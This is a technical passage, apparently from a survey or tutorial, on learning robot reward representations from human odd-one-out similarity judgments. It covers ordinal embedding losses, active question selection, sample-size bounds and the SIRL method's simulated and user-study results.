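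For a single person's robot, it is natural to ask that person, but a good representation can take hundreds of answers. Bobu and colleagues pooled 100 answers from each of ten users. Pooling works well if people notice the same features but weight them differently, because the representation only has to contain every feature that someone uses. It works badly for a feature that matters to one person in twenty, because that person's answers would look like noise. *Measuring Human-perceived Similarity in Heterogeneous Collections* (2018) fits a model of each user along with the shared map, and reports that allowing for disagreement greatly improves the fit.

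Some apparent disagreement is due to carelessness. Tamuz and colleagues at first got many answers that looked random, most of them from a few workers. They then limited how much each worker could do in a day and included check questions, 20% of the total, that nearly everyone answers the same way. Canal and colleagues repeated one question in every batch of 25 and discarded the batch if the two answers differed. Repeating a question seems to suit robot clips better, because it doesn't penalize a careful person for having an unusual view.

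Other questions have no good answer. Goodman describes three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Each pair shares exactly one color, so no disc is the odd one out by color. *Measuring Human-perceived Similarity in Heterogeneous Collections* criticizes the original method of Tamuz and colleagues for forcing a choice in such cases, and adds answers such as "I don't know", "neither" and "both". "Both" suggests that the two items are about equally close to the anchor, and "neither" suggests that both are far from it. "I don't know" may only mean that the person couldn't see the clip properly.

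If many people answer the same question, forcing a choice does little harm, because a near-even split reveals the tie. But most studies ask each question only once or twice, so a forced answer to a tie records an inequality that the person doesn't believe. Discarding the unclear cases leaves little data about how features compare, because these are often the cases in which several features change at once. Bobu and colleagues suggest recording how long people take to answer and giving slow answers less weight.

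### Choosing the next question

The researchers could draw triplets at random, or they could let an algorithm choose each question in light of the answers so far. Tamuz and colleagues' algorithm starts with some random questions about every object and fits a rough map. To choose the next question about object a, it treats the positions of all other objects as known and a's position as uncertain. For each candidate pair b and c, it calculates how much the answer should reduce that uncertainty:

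gain = H(now) − p × H(after "b") − (1 − p) × H(after "c")

H is the entropy of a's possible positions, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and p is the predicted probability that people say "b". To save time, the algorithm considers only a random sample of pairs and selects the question with the largest gain.

For example, suppose a is equally likely to be in any of four places, two near b and two near c. The entropy is 2 bits. If people always answered correctly, one answer would rule out two places and leave 1 bit, a gain of 1 bit. If they answer correctly only 80% of the time, the entropy after either answer is 1.72 bits and the gain is 0.28 bits. If all four places are near b, the answer is predictable before anyone is asked, and the gain is close to 0.

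The gain is also 0 if every possible place for a is equally far from b and c. People would then split 50–50 wherever a was, so their answers would reveal nothing about its location. An algorithm that just picked the question with the least predictable answer would waste questions on such cases.

The formula used to predict people's answers also affects which questions they are asked. Tamuz and colleagues' formula depends on the ratio of the two distances. They also tried one that depends on the difference, as the Bradley-Terry model does. It fitted the data well but led to poor questions because it favored extreme comparisons. To find out whether someone's hair has length x or x + 1, it would compare them with a bald person and someone whose hair has length 2x + 1. Comparing them with people whose hair has lengths x and x + 1 would be more useful.

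On a mixed set of 75 ties, 75 tiles and 75 flags, 10 random questions and 12 chosen by the algorithm per object worked as well as 35 random ones, reducing the total from 7,875 answers to 4,950. The team measured performance by how well 20 further questions could identify a secretly chosen object, and the reduction held only at certain levels of performance. They don't expect choosing questions to help much with very little data or a great deal. The mixed set also favors the algorithm, because a few answers reveal that an object is a flag and every later question can compare it with flags. A hundred similar arm movements may not fall into such distinct groups.

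Canal and colleagues improved the rule by counting the information an answer gives about all the objects in the question, not just the anchor. Their score is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the map were known exactly. Their method beat random questions in simulations and with the food photographs, and beat Tamuz and colleagues' rule in the simulations. Larger questions helped even after the team adjusted for the number of comparisons in each question. In the simulations, size made no difference when questions were selected at random, so much of the benefit came from choosing them well.

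Bobu and colleagues left active selection for trajectories to later work. They suggest basing questions on the current estimate of the important features, so that the questions become easier to answer as the estimate improves. Making questions easier is a slightly different goal from maximizing information, but the two overlap because Canal and colleagues' score already discounts questions that people would disagree on whatever the map looked like. The test questions should be random, whichever rule is used to pick the training questions, because an algorithm that selects difficult comparisons produces answers that don't represent the full set of comparisons.

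### Machines as judges

A program can answer triplet queries at almost no cost. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) describes how to get 20 million odd-one-out answers from a vision network by finding which two of three images produce the most similar activity in a late layer. These answers are useful for studying the network and comparing its dimensions with those from the human answers. However, a robot trained on them would learn the network's measure of similarity rather than the user's.

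Language models can give similarity judgments in words. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* gave people and models the same task and reached the conclusion in its title. The models it tested date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may do better. A robot designer could test a current model by collecting a few hundred human answers and checking whether the model agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.

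That check doesn't solve a problem specific to trajectories. A text model needs a description of each run, and whoever writes "the mug passes 20 centimeters from the laptop" has already decided that this distance is worth mentioning. Giving the model the clips instead would avoid this, but it would still have to guess which features this user cares about.

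## Computing distances from triplet answers

Although triplet answers don't give the size of any dissimilarity, a program can recover approximate distances if it has enough of them. It places each item as a point in a space and moves the points until their distances agree with as many answers as possible. Researchers call this the ordinal embedding problem. In its usual form, every answer reads "A is closer to B than to C", and an odd-one-out answer counts as two of these. Given a number of dimensions d, the program looks for positions y that minimize the number of answers it violates, meaning those for which

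‖y_A − y_B‖ > ‖y_A − y_C‖

For 100 robot trajectories in four dimensions, the result is a table of 400 numbers.

No map can satisfy contradictory answers. *Kernel functions based on triplet comparisons* (2016) describes 190,376 triplets about 100 food images that include 9,349 pairs of directly opposed answers, so any map violates at least 4.9% of them. Even without contradictions, the problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, as Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues (2019) note in *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms*. If the points must lie on a line, even getting close to the highest possible count of satisfied answers is provably hard, according to *Dimension-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Contrastive Embeddings for Triplets, Terminals & Top-k Nearest Neighbors* (2023). In practice, programs replace the count with a loss, a function that changes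 gradually as the points move.

### What the answers leave open

Shifting, rotating or mirroring the whole map doesn't change any of the distances. Enlarging it multiplies every distance by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Answers to triplet queries therefore can't determine where the map is centered, how it is oriented or how large it is.

This does little harm in reward learning. If the reward is a weighted sum of a trajectory's coordinates, different weights can make up for a rotation, a reflection or a change of scale. A shift adds the same constant to every trajectory's reward, which cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. But the axes have no meaning of their own, so a designer shouldn't expect the first coordinate to be "distance to the laptop".

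With few items, individual points can also move without changing the triplet answers. Suppose A, B and C lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3. With A and B fixed and C to their right, the triplet answers show only that C lies beyond 2, so it could be at 2.1 or at 200. Adding a fourth item, D, fixed at 4.5, narrows the range. C is closer to D than to B, so C must lie beyond 2.75, and A is closer to C than to D, so C must lie below 4.5.

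Kleindessner and von Luxburg proved in 2014 that this freedom vanishes as the number of items grows. As *Fast Stochastic Ordinal Embedding with Variance Reduction and Adaptive Step Size* (2019) summarizes their theorem, a map that preserves the order of all pairwise distances must place every item within ε of its correct position, up to shifts, rotations, reflections and scaling, and ε goes to zero as items are added. The theorem requires comparisons between any two pairs of items, even pairs that share no item. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal and External Unfolding* (2023) also covers the case where only triplet comparisons are available, provided that none are missing.

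*Some theory for ordinal embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) builds on the 2014 proof but leaves open how fast the error can shrink at best and how many wrong comparisons a map can tolerate. *Recovering metric from full ordinal information* (2015) mentions a known rate at which the error shrinks when the items fill out a bounded, connected region. Robot trajectories may not fill out such a region, for example if every recorded path passes the laptop either well to the left or well to the right. A robot also gets only a small, error-prone sample of answers, so these theorems mainly establish that distances are recoverable in principle.

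### Five ways to penalize a violated answer

The answer "A is closer to B than to C" fits the current map if b < c, where b is the distance from A to B on the map and c is the distance from A to C. The best-known methods differ mainly in how they penalize answers that don't fit.

Agarwal, Lanckriet and colleagues (2007), in *Generalized Non-metric Multidimensional Scaling* (GNMDS), require c² to exceed b² by at least 1 and penalize any shortfall. The 1 is arbitrary, but without a margin the program could put every point in the same place. They solve for the table of inner products between points instead of the coordinates. Squared distances are linear in the table's entries, so the problem is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global one. Limiting the number of dimensions would make the problem non-convex, so they instead penalize the sum of the table's diagonal entries, which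 encourages but does not guarantee a map with few dimensions.

The crowd kernel of Tamuz and colleagues and the two methods from *Stochastic Triplet Embedding* (van der Maaten and Weinberger, 2012) assign a probability to each answer a person could give. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the answer the person gave.

- Crowd kernel: P = (μ + c²) / (2μ + b² + c²), where μ is a small constant.
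- Stochastic triplet embedding (STE): P = exp(−b²) / (exp(−b²) + exp(−c²)).
- t-distributed STE (t-STE): the same as STE, with (1 + b²/α)^(−(α+1)/2) in place of exp(−b²) and likewise for c. The usual α is one less than the number of dimensions.

STE is the Bradley-Terry model with the negative squared distance in place of the reward. The fifth method, soft ordinal embedding (SOE), comes from Terada and von Luxburg. It resembles GNMDS with unsquared distances, so its loss is max(0, 1 + b − c).

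The methods treat wrong answers differently. Suppose C is 2 units from A. The table shows how much each loss drops per unit that B moves toward A. I set μ to 0 for the crowd kernel and α to 1 for t-STE.

| Method | B at 0.5 (map agrees with the answer) | B at 3 (map disagrees) | B at 10 (map disagrees strongly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMDS | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Crowd kernel | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| STE | 0.02 | 6 | 20 |
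| t-STE | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| SOE | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A strong disagreement late in training often means that the answer is wrong, because many other answers have put B far from A. GNMDS pulls hardest in this case. STE's pull also keeps growing with distance, because its stated objective is the sum of the log-probabilities. Van der Maaten and Weinberger write that this pull nearly vanishes, which would be true if the program maximized the sum of the probabilities instead. t-STE's pull fades, so a few odd answers can't move a point far across the map. t-STE also keeps pulling when the map already agrees with the answer, which gathers similar items into tight groups.

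"Stochastic Triplet Embedding" criticizes the crowd kernel for concentrating on strong violations. This concentration appears in the crowd kernel's push on C but not in its pull on B. When C is only 0.1 from A and B is 10 from A, the push on C is about 20, against 0.2 for t-STE. This difference depends heavily on μ. In two dimensions, with α = 1, the t-STE probability is (1 + c²) / (2 + b² + c²), which is the crowd-kernel formula with μ = 1.

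Their experiments were a weak test of how the methods handle wrong answers. The first used 100,000 error-free triplets computed from the pixels of handwritten digits. The second used answers from a survey about musicians, but the team had removed the inconsistent ones, which cut the data from 22,310 triplets to 9,107.

### One gradient step by hand

Put three items on a line at A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0.8, and suppose a person answers that A is closer to B than to C. The map disagrees, since b² = 1 and c² = 0.64. STE gives this answer the probability

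P = 1 / (1 + exp(b² − c²)) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.36)) = 0.411

Training moves each point in the direction that raises log P. The slope of log P is −(1 − P) times the slope of b² − c², and 1 − P is 0.589. Moving B to the right raises b² at a rate of 2, so B's slope is −0.589 × 2 = −1.178. Moving C to the right raises c² at a rate of 1.6, so C's slope is 0.589 × 1.6 = +0.942. Moving A to the right lowers b² at a rate of 2 and c² at a rate of 1.6, so b² − c² falls at a rate of 0.4 and A's slope is 0.589 × 0.4 = +0.236. With a step size of 0.1, each point moves by a tenth of its slope.

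| Point | Before | Slope of log P | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.236 | 0.024 |
| B | 1 | −1.178 | 0.882 |
| C | 0.8 | +0.942 | 0.894 |

The distance from A to B falls from 1 to 0.859, and the distance from A to C rises from 0.8 to 0.871. The map now only just matches the answer, with P at about 0.505. The three slopes add up to zero because shifting the whole map would not change any of the distances.

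The factor 1 − P makes the program move the points more when the map gave the answer a low probability. If the map had already given this answer a probability of 0.99, the factor would have been 0.01 and the points would hardly have moved. In real training, the program moves each point according to the sum of the slopes from all the answers that involve it, and repeats this for hundreds of rounds.

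### How many answers a map needs

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, proved that settling every triplet comparison among n items in d dimensions takes at least on the order of d n log n answers. Their proof adds one item at a time and assumes that the exact positions of the earlier items are known, which makes the task easier.

The new item's distances to the k earlier items rank them from nearest to farthest. For any two earlier items, the points equally far from both form a boundary, and the new item is closer to whichever of the two is on its side. These boundaries cut the space into cells, with one possible ranking per cell. Ten items on a line have 45 midpoints and so at most 46 cells, which means at most 46 of the 3,628,800 orderings of ten items are possible. In d dimensions, the number of cells grows roughly like k^(2d).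 A yes-no answer provides at most one bit of information, so identifying the cell takes on the order of d log k answers. Adding this up over all n items gives a total on the order of d n log n answers.

For 100 items in four dimensions, 4 × 100 × log₂ 100 is about 2,700 answers, ignoring constant factors. That is just over half a percent of the 485,100 possible anchored questions. At the pace of the workers in Tamuz and colleagues' study, collecting these answers would take under two hours, while answering every question would take about 320.

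The bound is the minimum number of questions needed when the questions are well chosen and the answers contain no errors. Jamieson and Nowak only conjecture that some method comes within a constant factor of it. Their algorithm skips every question whose answer already follows from earlier ones, and needed far fewer questions than ordinary sorting in simulations with up to 30 items and three dimensions.

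They also proved that settling every comparison with random questions takes on the order of n³ of them, or nearly all. A new item's cell has at least d boundaries, and the program must ask about each one to be sure of the cell. If it has asked a random half of the questions, the chance that it has asked four particular ones is about 1 in 16. But a robot rarely needs to settle every comparison. The missing ones tend to be near-ties, and a map that gets a few of these wrong may still be usable.

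### A guarantee for noisy answers

Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016) analyzed random questions with unreliable answers in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*. Each answer is right with a probability above one half, and the probability can differ from question to question. They compare the average loss of the fitted map on new random questions with that of the true map. With m answers, the gap is at most

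8Lγ √(18 d n log n / m) + Lγ √(288 log(2/δ) / m)

with probability at least 1 − δ. L is the steepness of the loss, and γ limits how far points can be from the center. The important part is the ratio of d n log n to m. Twice as many items need slightly more than twice as many answers, and halving the gap takes four times as many.

The constants are too large for planning a study. For 100 items in four dimensions, with L = γ = 1 and 2,700 answers, the first term is about 28, whereas a map that gives every answer a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Reducing the first term to 0.1 would take about 210 million answers.

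Recovering distances is harder than predicting answers. To recover them, Jain and colleagues need to know exactly how the probability of an answer depends on the distances. If STE's formula is right and 73% of people say that A is closer to B than to C, then the squared distance from A to C is about 1 larger than the squared distance from A to B. Even all such differences together don't determine the distances, because adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the differences unchanged. The number of dimensions determines the constant. For example, points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line are 1, 2 and 3 apart, and the first two distances add up to the third. Adding 1 to each squared distance changes the distances to 1.41, 2.24 and 3.16, which can't fit on a line because the first two add up to 3.65.

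If the assumed formula is wrong, the map can predict most answers and still distort the distances. People probably answer less reliably when they have to trade off two features than when only one varies, even if the distances are the same, and none of the formulas above allows for that.

### Which algorithm to use

Vankadara and colleagues ran about 500 experiments with ten algorithms on 15 datasets of a few hundred to more than half a million items. They computed the triplets from known positions, so they could measure how well each algorithm recovered the original layout, in addition to how many new triplets it predicted correctly.

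SOE had the lowest error on new triplets on all six datasets in the main comparison. GNMDS and the crowd kernel were among the worst. On the three datasets small enough for them, GNMDS got 20% to 35% of new triplets wrong and the crowd kernel 16% to 35%. Both optimize the table of inner products. A version of the crowd kernel that moves the points directly generally did better, so the way a program searches can matter as much as its loss. (Von Luxburg is an author of both SOE and the comparison. The team also tuned every method except its own neural network on a single artificial dataset and ran GNMDS without its penalty on dimensions, which may have put it at a disadvantage.)

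Moving the points directly makes the problem non-convex, so a program can get stuck in a local minimum, an arrangement that no small movement improves although a better one exists. Vankadara and colleagues checked for this on error-free data, for which a perfect map existed, by counting the training triplets each map violated. SOE came close to zero violations every time. The neural network got stuck on a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, even though its loss is nearly the same as SOE's. Many algorithms give different results from different random starting positions, and *Lens depth function and k-relative neighborhood graph* (2016) gives this as one reason to skip the map and work directly from the answers. Running the program several times and keeping the map with the lowest loss is a simpler precaution.

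The comparison also gives a more practical estimate of how many answers to collect. On most datasets, no algorithm recovered the layout better than random positions would when it had fewer than half of n d log n random triplets. The error fell sharply between half and all of n d log n, and 2 n d log n triplets were enough for good maps. For 100 trajectories in four dimensions, that is about 5,300 error-free answers, using base-2 logarithms as before.

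SOE's lead disappeared when the team added errors. With moderate to high noise, SOE, STE, t-STE and the direct version of the crowd kernel performed about equally well. People's answers are probably this noisy, given how often two people disagree about the same triplet. For a robot, the choice among these four methods should therefore matter less than the number and quality of the answers. STE is available in the Python library cblearn.

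Vankadara and colleagues found that two algorithms from 2019 had no consistent advantage in speed or accuracy over older, simpler methods. Both algorithms first position a few landmark items and then place all others relative to them, which is meant to save time with large collections.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

More dimensions always make it easier to satisfy the training answers. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with enough dimensions, a map can perfectly reproduce any complete ranking of pairwise dissimilarities. Their construction adds the same constant to all dissimilarities, which makes every item almost equally far from every other. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the program has found the features people use.

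With too few dimensions, the program can infer wrong answers to questions that nobody asked, because a small space allows only some answers. *Relative Comparison Kernel Learning with Auxiliary Kernels* (2013) shows that, in the worst case, every inferred answer could be the opposite of what people would say.

The usual way to choose the number of dimensions is to hold out some answers, fit maps with one, two, three or more dimensions to the rest, and pick the smallest number after which the error on the held-out answers stops falling. The two inequalities from an odd-one-out answer must go in the same set, either training or held-out, and so must repeated answers to the same question. Otherwise the training set contains some of the test information.

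Agarwal and colleagues used a similar procedure to study how people perceive gloss. They showed 75 people computer-generated pictures of the same bunny in 55 materials and collected 15,000 anchored answers. They varied the penalty and chose its value using ten rounds of held-out answers, rather than fixing the number of dimensions. The best map mispredicted 21.3% of held-out answers, and reducing it to two dimensions raised the error by only half a percentage point. One dimension followed brightness and the other ran from shiny to matte. Distances computed from the materials' physical measurements mispredicted 37.5% of the answers.

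Two people disagreed about 17% of the time, and the team took this as the lowest error any map could reach. The limit is probably nearer 9%, because a map only has to match the majority answer. Some of the gap between the 21% error and that 9% may come from features that two dimensions can't represent.

Such features can be hard to detect with a small test set. With 100 held-out answers and an accuracy of 75%, chance alone shifts the result by about 4 percentage points, and with 1,000 answers the uncertainty is still 1.4 points. Suppose that whether a cup is open decides 2% of the answers. A dimension for it can improve accuracy by at most 2 points, so this procedure might discard the dimension as noise, even though whether the cup is open matters a lot when the robot carries coffee. Designers who know of such a feature can include more clips in which it varies.

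Maps that predict held-out triplets equally well can still differ in usefulness. On the digits, all four methods that van der Maaten and Weinberger compared correctly predicted 63% to 66% of held-out triplets in two dimensions. But guessing each digit from its nearest neighbor on the map gave an error rate of 66% with t-STE and more than 80% with the others. This advantage may be specific to that setup, because Vankadara and colleagues found that STE preserved neighborhoods better than t-STE on seven of ten datasets.

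### From a table of points to a function

All of these methods produce a table with one row per item, so every new trajectory requires new answers. The neural network that Vankadara and colleagues tested has the same limitation because its input is an item's number in the list. They had to supply more triplets about each new item before the network could place it.

A network φ that computes the position from the recorded states needs no such answers. In the loss, φ(A), φ(B) and φ(C) replace the three points. The slopes from the worked example then pass backward through the network and change its weights, so one answer about three trajectories shifts the positions of all trajectories, including those nobody has seen. Bobu and colleagues trained their robot's representation this way, using a margin loss.

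The theorems above don't cover this step, because they count the answers needed to fix the n × d coordinates of points that can move freely. In Bobu and colleagues' tabletop task, 2,037 numbers described each trajectory. Even a linear map from these to four dimensions has 8,148 weights, while 100 trajectories have only 400 coordinates in that space. Infinitely many such maps could therefore reproduce almost any placement of those 100 trajectories exactly, yet place the next one differently. Some might use the distance to the laptop, and others a spurious feature that happened to correlate with it in the recordings.

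The index-based network satisfied most triplets on many datasets by memorizing positions, even though its input, an item's number in a list, contains no information about the item. A network that receives real trajectories could do the same, so a good fit proves little. Held-out questions about trajectories from training would not detect this, because a memorized map answers them well too. The test has to hold out whole trajectories, so that every question includes at least one the network has never seen.

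## Training a robot's representation on which behaviors people find alike

Bobu and colleagues built SIRL (similarity-based implicit representation learning) to turn odd-one-out answers about robot movements into a function that also works on movements nobody has judged. A group of people first teaches one shared representation by saying which movements are alike, and each person then teaches their own reward using that representation. The usual alternative is to collect preferences or demonstrations for many tasks and hope that a good representation emerges.

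### From three clips to a reward

The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw three trajectories at random from a large pool and show them to a person.
2. Ask which two are most alike.
3. After collecting enough answers, train a network φ that turns a whole trajectory into a few numbers (six in the simulations). Training moves the two alike trajectories closer together and the third one farther away.
4. Freeze φ, so that later training can't change it.
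5. Ask one person preference queries, and train a second network to compute that person's reward from φ's output, using the Bradley-Terry model.

A new person, or the same person with a new task, only has to go through the last step.

Suppose someone answers that P₁ and P₂ are alike and N is the odd one out. The loss in step 3 is then

max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0)

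where d is the squared distance between two trajectories in φ's output and α is the margin. Each member of the alike pair is the anchor once.

For example, let the squared distances be 0.4 between P₁ and P₂, 1.0 between P₁ and N, and 1.2 between P₂ and N, with a margin of 1. The two terms are 0.4 − 1.0 + 1 = 0.4 and 0.4 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.2, so the loss is 0.6. The distances already match the answer, since P₁ and P₂ are the closest pair, but N is not yet a full margin farther away. Training therefore keeps moving P₁ and P₂ closer together and N farther from both. Giving every trajectory the same output would produce a loss of 2 per answer, so the margin discourages that shortcut here too.

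Each term has the same form as the GNMDS penalty and is also sensitive to wrong answers. GNMDS's poor results with a table of inner products are only weak evidence about how the penalty works in a neural network.

### Two simulated robots

Bobu and colleagues first tested SIRL with simulated people in two environments.

| | GridRobot | JacoRobot |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 5-by-5 grid with two obstacles and a laptop | Seven-jointed arm at a table with a laptop and a human |
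| One trajectory | Nine positions and a final angle | 21 states of 97 numbers each |
| Inputs to φ | 19 | 2,037 |
| True features | Distance to each of the three objects, size of the angle | Height above the table, tilt, horizontal distance to the laptop, distance to the human |

The simulated people answered similarity questions by calculating the four true features and picking the two trajectories closest together. Their rewards were weighted sums of the same four features. They never made mistakes and always gave the features the same importance when judging similarity. The simulations therefore test whether a network can learn a representation from ideal answers, but not whether real people's answers reflect the features their rewards depend on.

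SIRL competed with four other ways of preparing a representation:

- VAE, a variational autoencoder, compresses each trajectory and learns to reconstruct it, without any human input.
- MultiPref learns from the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people at once.
- SinglePref learns from the preferences of one ideal person who weighs all four features equally.
- Random is an untrained network with random weights.

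SIRL, MultiPref and SinglePref each received the same number of answers, from 100 to 1,000. This slightly favors SIRL, because a choice among three pairs can give up to 1.58 bits of information and a choice between two trajectories at most 1 bit.

The team scored the representations in two ways. Feature prediction error is the error a linear formula makes when it predicts the four true features from the frozen representation. Test preference accuracy is how often a reward built on the representation ranks new pairs correctly, averaged over 20 randomly chosen rewards. The team trained each reward on 10 to 190 preference queries.

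With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL beat every alternative on both scores in both environments. In GridRobot, 100 answers worked about as well as 1,000. But with 100 answers in JacoRobot, SIRL by itself led to rewards no better than chance, and SIRL starting from an autoencoder did only as well as the autoencoder. Both versions beat the alternatives there with 500 and 1,000 answers.

Bobu and colleagues attribute the chance-level result to freezing the representation φ, since preference queries can't restore features that φ lacks. Freezing still worked better overall for SIRL, but every other method did better when reward training could also adjust the representation. The comparisons use the better setting for each method. An unfrozen random network is an ordinary reward network that learns from raw input, so beating it means that training on the similarity answers worked better than no prior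 training.

Several hundred answers is a lot to ask of one person. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) found that people took an average of 27 seconds to pick a favorite from three robot behaviors. If similarity questions take as long, 100 answers would take 45 minutes and 1,000 would take seven and a half hours. But SIRL's answers can come from many people, and they only need to be collected once for each robot and setting.

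### When a random network does better

Random, an untrained network, often beat the networks that had first learned from preferences. In GridRobot, MultiPref with 50 people even had a higher feature prediction error than Random. Bobu and colleagues think that the preference-trained networks learned properties that correlated with the preferences in training but did not determine them, a bias that an untrained network doesn't have.

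SinglePref shows another way this can happen. Its ideal person's reward is the sum of the four features, so a network can predict that person's preferences from the sum alone. A run with a height of 0.9 and a laptop distance of 0.1 gets the same reward as a run with 0.5 for both, if the other two features match. Training on these preferences therefore doesn't push the network to distinguish the two runs, although a later user who cares only about height needs it to. A similarity question can separate them because the simulated person compares the runs feature by feature before adding anything up.

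Learning from several people should help, since ten different weighted sums of four features are usually enough to work out all four. But with 1,000 answers in total, ten people provide 100 each, while 50 people provide only 20 each, which leaves little data on each person. MultiPref did better with 10 people than with 50 in GridRobot, and adding people did not reliably help in JacoRobot. A designer who uses MultiPref has to guess how many people to include, while SIRL can pool all its answers because none of them refers to a particular reward.

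Starting SIRL from the autoencoder improved the rewards in GridRobot but made them worse in JacoRobot. Learning to reconstruct JacoRobot's 2,037 correlated numbers, many of which describe joint positions and rotations that the simulated person ignored, is poor preparation for finding four features. Bobu and colleagues still think learning without human input could remove obviously irrelevant details before people answer any questions, but they leave open how to combine it with human input.

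### A laptop that never moves

Neither score directly measures whether SIRL avoids spurious features. Suppose four of φ's six outputs hold the true features and a fifth holds the position of the arm's elbow. Feature prediction error would be zero, because the linear formula can ignore the fifth output, but a reward trained on a few preferences might still use it.

Test preference accuracy would expose such a reward only if the elbow stopped correlating with the preferences in the test pairs, but those pairs came from the same pool of trajectories as the training pairs. Tien and colleagues' Reacher arm failed in nine out of ten runs with a reward that had passed this kind of test. Bobu and colleagues did not train policies on SIRL's rewards, so they measured how well the rewards rank recorded movements but not how a robot would behave when optimizing them.

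The 19 inputs in GridRobot are nine pairs of coordinates and an angle, and none of them gives the laptop's position. φ can therefore learn "distance to the laptop" only as a fact about places on the grid. If someone moved the laptop to another corner, φ would give every trajectory the same output as before, which is the "stay left" error again. JacoRobot's inputs do include the positions of objects, but the published procedure for generating its trajectories varies the arm's start, goal and path, with no mention of moving the laptop or the human. If these stayed in place, similarity answers could not teach the network to follow a laptop that moves. The feature traces of Ngui and colleagues had the same problem when only the arm moved. Moving the laptop between the three clips would be an easy improvement.

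GridRobot is also small enough for φ to memorize. If the agent moves one cell at a time, only 70 eight-step routes connect two opposite corners, and with seven possible angles for each route, there are 490 trajectories. A thousand questions contain 3,000 clips, so nearly all of these trajectories would appear in training several times. JacoRobot is a better test of how φ handles new trajectories. Its pool comes from 10,000 pairs of start and goal positions, so with one trajectory per pair, 1,000 random questions would leave about 74% of the pool unseen.

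### Ten people and a robot arm

For the user study, Bobu and colleagues removed the human figure from JacoRobot and kept two features, height above the table and distance to the laptop. They recruited ten people aged 20 to 28 from around their campus, most of whom had a technical background. Participants could replay each movement and rotate the scene. The interface also drew the path of each movement, which the team had found made comparison easier.

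After an explanation of the two features and some practice, each person answered 100 similarity questions and only afterward received a scenario that fixed a preference. In one scenario, smoke in the kitchen meant the robot should stay high above the table. Each person then answered 100 preference queries according to their scenario, and the team repeatedly trained a reward on 70 of these and tested it on the other 30.

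The representation trained on all 1,000 similarity answers had about half the feature prediction error of Random (p < .0001). Its rewards also ranked the participants' test pairs more accurately on average (p = .025). Bobu and colleagues say this effect was much smaller than in the simulations, and they blame the difficulty of judging three-dimensional movement on a flat screen, where some people changed their minds about which runs were alike after turning the view. Noise in the preference answers probably contributed too, because both methods did slightly better when simulated people answered the preference queries.

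The team tested whether the representation would work for someone who had not helped to build it. For each of the ten people, they trained it on the other nine people's similarity answers, then used it to learn the remaining person's reward. Accuracy was almost the same as when that person had contributed, and still better than Random's (p = .043). A newcomer could therefore skip the similarity questions and answer only preference queries.

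This is good evidence that the representation transfers to people who care about the same things. However, the tenth person had heard the same explanation of height and laptop distance as the other nine, and the experimenters assigned that person's preference. A harder test would use a newcomer who cares about something the others did not, such as how fast the arm moves near their face, because the frozen representation might not capture it.

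The only baseline in this study was Random, which Bobu and colleagues chose because it had been the best realistic alternative in the simulations. The study therefore shows that 1,000 similarity answers from real people are better than none, but it didn't test whether they are better than 1,000 additional preference answers from the same people. Preferences from real people might train a better or worse representation than the simulated ones did.

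The representation's rewards were slightly more accurate for the six people whose scenarios involved both height and laptop distance, which suggests that the representation mixed the two features. If φ stores "high and far from the laptop" as a single number, that number suits someone who wants both but makes it harder to learn a reward for someone who wants only one.

### Is similarity independent of preference?

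The main argument for SIRL is that a person's similarity answers should stay the same whatever they want the robot to do that day. Bobu and colleagues argue that a reward for one task may ignore a feature that matters for another, while similarity questions draw on everything the person has in mind for the robot.

Participants had trouble trading off the two features, which is evidence against full independence. The table uses three invented runs to show why this happens, with height and laptop distance measured from 0 to 1. Run A has a height of 0.2 and a laptop distance of 0.2, run B has 0.3 and 0.8, and run C has 0.8 and 0.3. The last three columns give squared distances for people who weigh the features differently.

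| Pair | Equal weights | Height counts double | Laptop distance counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| A and C | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| B and C | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A person who cares more about height picks A and B, a person who cares more about the laptop picks A and C, and a person who cares about both equally can only guess. If A and B differed only in height and C differed from both in height as well, all three would give the same answer.

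The format of the question may add to the problem. *VICE* (2022), which presents a way of modeling odd-one-out answers about objects, speculates that these questions lead people to consider more dimensions than questions with a fixed reference item do, because people have to compare all three pairs. Considering more dimensions should help discover features, but it also means more trade-offs.

A reward can correct for unequal weights unless a feature's weight is close to zero. If people count height double, the height direction of the representation stretches by a factor of about 1.4, and the reward can compensate by giving height a smaller weight. But if people give a feature almost no weight, the representation may lose it, because their answers barely depend on it. For example, someone who has only thought about spills might ignore how close the arm comes to other people, then want that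 feature a month later.

Disagreement between people is less harmful than it looks, too. Suppose one person picks A and B, another picks A and C, and the margin is 1. As long as none of the penalty terms has reached zero, the two losses add up to

d(A, B) + d(A, C) − 2 d(B, C) + 4

Training on both answers therefore keeps A close to both B and C, and pushes B and C apart. This is the right arrangement for someone with equal weights. The two people's answers contradict each other, but both rule out B and C as the most similar pair.

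The user study can't show how much people's similarity judgments depend on their preferences. Participants answered the similarity questions before they had a scenario, so their assigned preferences could not influence those answers. The briefing also made participants unlikely to overlook a feature. A direct test would give half of the participants a scenario first and compare their similarity answers with the other half's. A stronger version would also avoid telling any participants which features matter.

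### Questions that isolate a feature

Bobu and colleagues' untested idea of basing each new question on the current estimate of the important features could avoid many of these trade-offs.

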